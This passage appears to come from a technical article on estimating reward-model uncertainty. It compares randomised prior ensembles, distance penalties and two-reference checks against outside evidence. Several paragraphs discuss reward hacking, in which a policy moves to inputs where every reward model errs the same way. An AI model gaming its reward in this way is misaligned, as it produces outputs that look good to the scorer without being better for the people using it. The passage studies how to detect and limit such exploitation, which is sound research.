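Randomised prior functions and similar methods make ensemble members differ where the data don't constrain them. If D lies far from the data, these methods could raise its σ. D's σ is now 0.06, and with β = 1 it would have to exceed about 0.84 for C to rank above D. Whether it does depends on the scale the designer chose for the random differences, so the resulting σ partly reflects a decision to distrust unfamiliar inputs.

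These methods can't help if D resembles training examples with wrong labels, because training then forces every member to fit those labels. They also need enough of the network to be trainable. This is consistent with earlier work, cited in *UMM-RM* (2025), in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. The comparison does not show that either kind of ensemble detects errors that all its members share.

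**Distance penalties.** Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles fail because a policy can move to regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, and they expect MC dropout to have the same weakness. They recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data, but did not test any. Zhang and colleagues' penalty U and BSPO's support test both take this general approach, and each did better than ensemble penalties in its own paper's comparisons.

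A distance penalty would probably catch some of the five trends and miss others. A summary twice as long as almost any in the data is an unusual input, so the penalty would apply to it. But 8% of the assistant answers in the data were lists, so each new list would look familiar, and only the share of lists in the whole output would be unusual. A developer could monitor that share, but only after thinking to count lists. Distance penalties also reject good candidates for being new, which is a serious drawback in a search for sequences better than any measured so far.

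### Checking against outside evidence

The table's second row has no "yes" entry, so detecting a bias common to all the labels requires evidence from outside the training process. Developers often check reward models against a stronger language model, which serves as the reference. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this reference is indistinguishable from an error that all members share. If the reference's errors have variance τ² and are independent of the members' errors, comparing the ensemble with the reference raises the estimated error variance by τ² and leaves the disagreement unchanged.

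Using two references can remove this inflation. The developer measures the ensemble's gap from each reference on every answer and removes any constant offset from each set of gaps. The developer then multiplies the two gaps for each answer and averages the products. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, they cancel in the average, leaving the ensemble's own error variance. Two similar language models would not meet this condition, but an exact checker and a language model might.

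In practice this takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers on GSM8K, where exact marking was one of the references. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while a typical variance estimate was 0.017, so the resulting limits were useless. They calculate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs. The rank correlation between their two learned references was only 0.42 on GSM8K. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so it was unclear what either reference measured there.

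Finding one large error is much easier than estimating a small average one. If a laboratory measured D once, with noise of standard deviation 1, the expected reading would be 0.5, compared with a prediction of 3.2. A gap of that size would usually justify a second measurement.
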